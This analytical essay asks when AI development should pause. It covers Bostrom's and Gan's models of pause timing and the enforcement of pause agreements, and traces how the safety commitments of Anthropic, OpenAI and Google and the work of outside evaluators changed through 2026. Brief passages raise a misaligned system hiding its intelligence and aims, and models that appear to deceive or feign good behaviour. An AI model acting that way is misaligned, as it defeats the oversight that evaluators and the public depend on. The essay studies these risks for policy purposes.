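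The American pause on gain-of-function funding lasted more than three times as long as officials had planned, but it ended. A late pause could become permanent too, so that risk is a better argument for setting an end date than for waiting.

### The case for starting now

People who want a pause as soon as possible reply that nobody can stop AI development the moment they decide to. Governments would first have to persuade the public, write workable rules and work out how to track chips. They would then have to negotiate with other countries, probably more than once. The talks that led to the 1963 nuclear test ban took five years, and even New START took almost a year.

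Governments can act faster when they are frightened. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, and it could probably order a few large companies to stop training almost as quickly. But it has no such power over Chinese companies, and stopping public use of a model does not stop its developer from building the next one. The argument that limits need long preparation is therefore stronger for international limits than for domestic ones.

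Progress may also be fastest when a late pause is due. In Gan's model, AI takes about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway to the final level of capability and only three to cover the rest. Three quarters of the risk falls in those last three months. If a government decided to stop when AI reached the halfway point and took three months to do it, AI would already have reached the final level. Gan assumed these proportions, but they illustrate a general problem. If AI speeds up its own development, a later pause leaves less room for error.

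The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants society to start "building the brakes", or developing the ability to slow AI development, even if it may not need them. Opponents of restraint can deny that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity goes extinct unless developers slow down a great deal. But to the extent that they admit such scenarios, he argues, their plan for them "is to die". He also worries that actually restricting AI development could concentrate power, give authoritarian governments an advantage or cause a backlash. He thinks these harms might outweigh the benefits of an available form of restraint even while the danger from AI is still significant, so supporting the ability to slow down doesn't settle when to use it.

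Small exercises in restraint can show whether safeguards work. Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day wait to cause a few weeks' delay, and he also values it as practice. After its first pause in 2026, OpenAI found that its new containment was too weak, and it was better to discover this then than with a more dangerous model.

It may also be hard to recognise the last safe moment to slow down. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and concludes that the driver has to stop because nobody in the car knows where the edge is. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also disputes Amodei's assurance that everyone would know if extremely capable AI existed, since a misaligned system might hide both its intelligence and its aims.

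The fog comparison could apply on any date, a weakness it shares with many arguments for waiting. A driver in 2016 did not know where the edge was either. To justify stopping in a particular year, Häggström needs some evidence that the edge is near, and the events of 2026 provide more of it than existed before. Stopping also does not reveal where the edge is, so safety research on existing models would have to continue.

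Delay increases opposition to a slowdown. Every year more investors, workers and governments depend on AI's continued growth, and companies get better tools for lobbying. This is the entrenchment Collingridge described. It affects even people who sincerely plan to stop later, because they will need the consent of others who will by then have more to lose.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

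Bostrom has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, so his 2026 paper surprised many readers. In it, he weighs the chance that superintelligence kills everyone against the near certainty that, without it, everyone alive will die of something else. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

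In the simplest version, the average person has 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The acceptable risk is this high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

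The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. If safety work reduces the remaining risk by the same proportion every year, people alive today gain the most expected years of life by launching when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is how fast the risk declines. For a decline of 20% a year, r is about 0.22. The table applies this formula to a launch that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if it happened today.

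| Decline in the risk each year | Launch once the risk is below | Best waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

Across a wide range of assumptions, Bostrom finds that long delays make sense when safety work moves at a moderate pace, and mainly when the initial risk is high. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it is very fast, researchers soon finish the useful part, so a long delay is unnecessary.

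People who care less about the distant future should usually favour a later launch, because they put less weight on the centuries they might gain. People who dislike risking the years they already have should also favour a later launch. An earlier launch makes more sense if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer. Giving priority to people who are worse off also favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

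The most relevant part of Bostrom's paper for the choice between early and late is its division of time into two phases. In the first phase, researchers have only weaker models to study and make moderate progress on safety. In the second, a system capable of superhuman work exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go very fast for the first weeks or months of this phase, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to stay fast for about another year, return to its first-phase rate for several years and then become very slow.

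On these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years at the start of the second phase. Sometimes it is even worth hurrying through the first phase to get there. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This generalizes Amodei's question about extra time.

Bostrom also considers safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe would fail most of them. Systems with risks of 10% and 20% would pass, on average, nine and eight tests out of ten, so it would be hard to distinguish them with only a few tests. With such tests, the best plan is a rule for deciding when to launch based on the results, rather than a fixed launch date. Under this rule, the system usually launches within a year or two unless it does badly on the tests.

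### Objections to Bostrom's paper

Häggström objects first that the paper counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work. But he showed in earlier research that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely. Whether they count is a question of values, which we can't settle by modeling timing. Häggström still thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, when powerful people might act on it.

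Häggström also doubts that most people would accept the bargain. He expects that, if asked, most would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for a dislike of gambling, but he bases his estimate of its strength on health economics, where the gambles are much smaller. Häggström would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, but Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

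Other critics raise the possibility of medical progress without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts could greatly change the answer. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they might reasonably wait 50 years for safer AI. He does not estimate how likely such progress is, although ordinary AI models may already be making it more likely.

The most serious problem with using the paper as a guide is that its advice depends on a late pause being possible. Bostrom concedes that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that its lead is only a few months. That developer would lose its lead if it paused for a few years, unless its rivals paused too. If all developers move quickly before the pause, they have less time to arrange a joint one.

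The gap between the two phases may also be narrower than in Bostrom's model. AI companies now use new models in their own research soon after training them, so a model may start to help build its successor before outsiders have tested it. Bostrom notes that deployment may be gradual and expects his main conclusions to hold, but they would hold only if someone could still identify a stage at which to stop.

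Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But it gives a strong reason to save some of the available time for the most capable models, and to take into account the people who will die during a long delay.

### How long could a pause last?

If a pause can last only a limited time, its starting date matters more. Gan's model of an agreement suggests that a pause may not last long, even if neither country openly moves ahead.

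The main example has a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy and has to rely more on its own slower research.

Now suppose that both countries agree to pause for 36 months while safety research continues. The gap between their models stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating in the second year can therefore train faster than one that starts in the first month, which leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

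| Month of the pause | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 |

The last column gives the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a secret programme. A figure of 0.032 means one discovery about every 31 months, which gives a 32% chance of discovery within the first 12 months. That is enough to deter cheating under the payoffs in the example, where each country values a joint pause at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1. A country caught cheating within those 12 months ends up in an open race, so cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement.

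As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the same 32% chance of detecting cheating before the follower catches up. But each country gains only 1.5 more from a joint pause than from a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, 1.5 pays for a detection rate of about 0.056 per month, which is enough to deter cheating as long as catching up takes at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9, and from then on the two countries would rather race than pay for the inspections they need.

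If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold until month 31.8. By then, a cheat would need more time to catch up than remains of the 36 months, so the planned restart would come first. Gan's game no longer applies at that point, but deterrence has not failed. If monitoring costs twice as much, countries would need a catch-up time of 13.79 months to agree. That time is only 12 months at the start, so they never agree.

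Several other changes move the date:

- If the leader needs two months to restart after it discovers cheating, the agreement can hold only until month 10.9.
- If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the result is also month 10.9.
- If both countries promise to do equal amounts of safety research, and inspectors verify it, the agreement can hold until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable.
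- If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months. At the assumed cost of monitoring, no agreement is possible.

### What the model cannot show

Gan chose values for the most important inputs instead of measuring them. He says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and his figure for the cost of monitoring is also illustrative. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month period all come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. He also assumes that the leader could cheat for 12 months before the follower lost its position, however long the pause had lasted. If that 12-month period shrinks as compute grows, the agreement can hold only until month 12.4.

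The results depend on how dangerous a race is. The payoffs above are based on a 40% chance that an open race ends in catastrophe. In Gan's fuller simulation the chance is 80%, so at first the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, even after catching the follower cheating. The threat to restart becomes believable enough to deter cheating only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. In a milder simulation, where the risk is 28%, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once.

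The model therefore does not establish that an 18-month pause would hold and a 20-month pause would not. It also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the leader's frozen AI model, although in Gan's own simulation the leader restarts and still finishes first. And it counts only the resources that inspections use, leaving out the secrets that inspectors learn, which are the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's account.

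The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. If compute keeps growing during a pause, each country has less time to respond to cheating, even though the visible gap doesn't change. In the model, an agreement that also stopped compute growth would remove this effect, because nothing else shortens the catch-up time. It would also reduce the overhang, another of the main worries about a long pause.

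The model gives some support to both sides of the argument about timing. If a pause can last only a year or two, countries should save it for when researchers can use it best. But countries can't start a pause without cheap monitoring, which someone has to develop beforehand. Racing for longer also has a drawback, since in Gan's simulation of a full-speed race, the time the follower needs to catch up drops from 12 months to as little as 9.9.

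### Pause first or agree first?

The AI Futures Project's advice combines an early stop with a late pause. Lifland wants the United States to pause before it negotiates an international slowdown, which would gain time and "signal seriousness to China". Only if the talks failed would the United States resume, slowly, while also trying to slow China down.

Gan summarises one version of the deal, the project's Plan A. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI advance to the level of top human experts, pause there in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in the audited centres. The pause therefore comes late, when researchers have very capable models to study. But it lasts 60 months, far beyond any date in Gan's main example, so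 it would probably need a limit on compute or much cheaper monitoring.

Many others want the agreement to come first. Amodei wants developers to coordinate a slowdown without sacrificing the American lead. In his November essay he describes seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". On this view, a country that stops before it has a deal gives up its leverage and cannot be sure that its rival will stop.

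Carlsmith's analysis of the race helps show when pausing first could work. He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. One of them expects a 50% chance of extinction if it rushes and gets there first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. Rushing looks better if the rival is rushing, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and few gains in power would be worth that. This resembles the milder case described at the start, in which each side would rather slow down with its rival than beat it. Each country's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so a visible pause by one could lead the other to pause too. Likewise, a country that rushes because it expects its rival to cheat could cause the rival to rush.

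But the rival has to see the danger in roughly the same way. If Chinese leaders think the risk of extinction is close to zero, they will see an American pause as a chance to catch up. Gan's equations give a rough idea of how much the leader would lose. In their simplest form, with both countries advancing at constant speeds, a leader that pauses for three months loses about 40% of its lead in capability, because the follower copies fastest while the gap is wide. The leader could widen the gap again after restarting, since the follower's own research is much slower. A one-year pause would erase the whole lead.

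Past agreements are somewhat encouraging. The Soviet Union halted nuclear tests in 1958 and Kennedy halted atmospheric tests in 1963 without first reaching a deal, and agreements followed both times. But neither government gave up much, and each could detect from outside whether the other had resumed testing. A country that paused AI training today would take a greater risk and have more trouble telling whether other countries were still training.

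The risk of requiring an agreement first is that the more reluctant government decides when restraint begins. American and Chinese officials have not started negotiating the speed of AI development, and in Gan's model an open race remains a stable outcome even when an agreement would make both countries better off. A short first pause, set to end well before the rival could catch up, would limit what a country could lose by moving first. For rivals who are nearly level, Bostrom describes a joint pause in which both suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

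## Do promises to slow down later hold?

People who disagree about whether to stop AI development now may still agree on the conditions for stopping later. In a conditional commitment, also called an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to slow down or stop if AI reaches a stated threshold. Anyone who says "not yet" should find such a promise easy to make, since they only have to specify when they would act. AI companies have made several of these commitments since 2018, and their models have now reached some of the thresholds.

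### How a conditional commitment works

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the basic form of a promise to slow down later. If a model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary. A usable promise needs a threshold, a test, a required response and somebody to judge. The threshold might be the ability to help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The test shows whether a model has reached the threshold, and the response could be better security, or a halt until better security exists. In company policies, the judge is nearly always the company itself.

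The test has to give early warning, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability after training has already built a model that someone could steal. Under its first policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety margin, measured in effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods). It dropped that figure in 2024 because the science of testing was "not currently mature enough" for a precise one.

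Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, made the political case for a pause that would take effect under stated conditions. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90%, and wrote that if everyone shared his views the world would pause at once. But some people thought the danger far-fetched, some expected safety research to keep up, and some cared more about staying ahead of other countries. He thought all of them could support a conditional pause and revise the conditions later. He also expected that regulation would be necessary, and that it would be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage. He later joined Anthropic.

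Sceptics might sign a promise to stop at a threshold because they doubt that models will reach it. Suppose stopping would cost a company $10 million. A manager who sees a 5% chance that models will reach the threshold expects the promise to cost $500,000. A worried colleague who puts the chance at 80% expects it to cost $8 million and thinks the safety is worth it. Both can accept the promise, but if models do reach the threshold, the manager faces the full $10 million instead of the $500,000 he expected.

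When *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggested a similar arrangement between states, a reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop".

### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI made the earliest and most generous of these promises in its charter of April 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory. It worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical condition for doing so might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

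OpenAI does not appear to have ever applied this clause to anyone. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, largely out of concern about safety. Outsiders can argue about a rival's chance of success, but OpenAI decides whether the rival counts as safety-conscious, and few companies conclude that a competitor is more careful than they are. As a result, OpenAI has never had to act on the clause, and nobody can show that it has broken its promise.

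### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the model for most later frameworks. Readers can trace the promise to slow down through the policy's revisions using the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Anthropic promises to pause training if its models outgrow its safety procedures |
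| October 2024 | 2.0 | Models that can copy themselves and act alone now prompt more testing, not automatic safeguards; full assessments come every six months instead of three |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it builds models at the level below |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Anthropic withdraws the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do |
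| April 2026 | 3.1 | Anthropic adds that it may still consider pausing in other cases |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Anthropic narrows the threshold for automated AI research |

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

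The first serious test came in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards that its policy required. In that sense it kept its word, but eight days before the release it had dropped the requirement that its security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. It explained that the main danger was large numbers of people using the model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from tricks that defeat the safeguards than from theft. The explanation is reasonable, but when a company relaxes a standard so soon before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting the standard or just making it easier to meet.

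The October 2024 change raises a similar problem. Anthropic had come to think that a model with the level of self-copying ability it first had in mind did not need the stricter safeguards. It said it had chosen that threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, proposes that developers guard against this kind of drift by asking what conditions they would have set in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people or feigns good behaviour, and acting on those. It argues that models have already met such conditions, so companies should pause. The exercise is a useful reminder of how far expectations have moved, but a threshold they would have chosen in 2020 may have been a bad guess.

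### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant so far. Until then, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told Time that promises to act alone made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*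 adds that the company cited a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before having to keep it. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, and both depend on its rivals. In the first, Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

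Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead would be hard to get. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises do not cover.

### The threshold of November 2026

The most important threshold in the current policy concerns recursive self-improvement. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold a year in effective compute, they would have to improve about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic must also think that progress is likely to accelerate further.

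In July the company added that a constant rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. It had a reason for the change, since a constant rate might just continue the existing trend, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach.

In August Anthropic reported that the acceleration was still less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the researchers involved on both sides doubted that the models had crossed the threshold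 by July.

Anthropic gave its answer in documents for its share sale. On 2 November it wrote that it might soon meet the threshold and that it had previously noticed a large acceleration only after it happened. Eight days later it said it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan for this stage is to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, to run ambitious security research, to assess its models' alignment systematically, and to publish reports that outsiders review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had already completed one part, a system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, in October, almost three months early. The company was also considering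 another revision, meant to keep people in charge of developing frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

Anthropic did slow down somewhat at the end of November, with its 14-day wait and pretraining delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also held back new models from general release because its tools for detecting misuse were not good enough. The original policy was meant to produce such decisions, but Anthropic now makes them case by case.

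In August, Mowshowitz had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expected companies to act on an obvious danger that their rules had missed. The first prediction was not quite right, since Anthropic declared this threshold met before any existing model had clearly crossed it. But by then the declaration required much less of the company than it would have under a promise to pause. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) came out eight days after the filing.

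### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 graded the danger from each model as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that grade was high or below. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the grades to high and critical and stopped tracking persuasion as one of the main dangers. It also said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

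OpenAI's models have reached both grades. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological weapons, as a precaution, and released it with the safeguards that grade required. In August 2026, OpenAI began a partial pause before it was sure that Astra had reached Critical. An early warning should prompt action before the danger is certain, but OpenAI had promised to halt development, and the partial pause only partly kept that promise. OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause about competitors.

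Google DeepMind promised less from the start. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 said that if a model approached a critical capability and no adequate safeguard was ready, the response might include pausing release or development. In February 2025 Google added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That spring Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for hacking. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, tested more often and sped up work on safeguards, but did not hold the model back. This was consistent with the framework, which left the response largely to Google's discretion.

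In little more than a year, all three companies had made part of their promises depend on what their competitors do. If each company promises to stop if the others do, they can all keep their promises whether everyone stops or no one does. The promises still have some value, because a company that would rather slow down with its rivals than beat them has now said so.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to define the risks it considered intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold, and the text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less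 careful.

Most of the largest companies published the framework they had promised by the deadline, but xAI produced only a draft and then missed its own date for finishing it, and several others published nothing in time. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety information about the model. Google said it was honouring the commitments.

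No signatory has announced that it reached an intolerable risk that it could not reduce. This is weak evidence that the promise works, because each company sets its own threshold. Anthropic now will not promise to meet its own safety recommendations unless others do the same, which goes back on the idea, if not the letter, of the Seoul text's promise to stop whatever others do.

### Was this foreseeable?

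Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the revision, concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

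The worry about less careful rivals predates 2026. Karnofsky listed it in 2023 among the risks of a badly designed pause, in which cautious people might drop out of AI development while others raced ahead. The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe. In a footnote to the second version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act. In February 2026 the company turned this narrow exception into its general policy.

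Some critics say they never believed the promise. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter asked for evidence that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, had distrusted the policy from the start, and pointed out that memory is unreliable after the event. The request is fair, but the documents show whether the promise held.

Anthropic's argument may still be right, but it was just as good in September 2023, when the promise required no sacrifice from Anthropic and helped its reputation. If the company thought then that it would not stop while rivals continued, it should have promised to stop only if they did. The old policy did lead Anthropic to build safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before the model needed them, and the company says such deadlines forced it to do work that would otherwise have lost out to commercial priorities.

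The problem is that an AI company can rewrite its policy alone, just when the policy becomes hard to keep. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also revised their limits, but they did so together.

### Evaluators inside the company

If a company judges its own thresholds, outsiders need some way to check its judgement. Anthropic began giving METR staff employee-like access in October 2026. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six of them received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

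METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

A larger study shows that evaluators can learn things they may not be able to pass on. Between August and October 2026, METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this estimate was uncertain. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised the team, and reasonable changes to its analysis of test scores gave anything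 from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proving compliance and keeping secrets. An evaluator who sees everything and reports only a verdict is close to the neutral inspector they suggested, but rivals and the public must trust the evaluator.

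METR published its findings on 5 November, five days before Anthropic declared that its threshold had been met. Anthropic had already said on 2 November that it might soon declare this, so METR's findings were probably not the only reason it did. But outside scrutiny made it harder for the company to say nothing.

An evaluator cannot order a company to stop. Amodei's comparison of evaluators with bank supervisors leaves out the supervisors' most important power, which is to restrict the business of a bank they find unsound. If METR finds a model dangerous, it can tell the public, but the company decides what to do.

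### Internal reviews and state laws

OpenAI's rules of November 2026, described in its post *Managing frontier AI risk*, tie decisions about whether to continue to events that are certain to happen. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release, so employees don't have to notice that a model has crossed a line before anybody asks whether to continue. It has also introduced safety cases, in which developers must argue from evidence that a system is safe, and it can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But its own staff run the reviews, and it can change the rules, as it changed its earlier framework.

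Three American states have turned parts of these frameworks into law. None of the laws names a capability at which a company must stop.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and to protect whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and that fines for a first violation reach $1 million.
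- The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

New York came closest to requiring restraint. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the ban would not have covered training. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban before the law took its final form.

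California's SB 53 can make a voluntary promise binding for a while. If a company's framework under the law included a promise to pause, the state could fine the company for breaking it. But the company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine, $1 million per violation, is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. A company that expects a state to enforce its promises also has a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be the text that California would enforce.

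European rules go a little further. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and each company writes its own definition of acceptable, but European officials can examine how it applied the definition.

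Amodei's proposed federal law would move the decision to pause outside the company. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested that a government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that such a law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The agency would still need a threshold it could apply. Even with full access to its own data, Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and July 2026 before deciding in November that it had met the definition.
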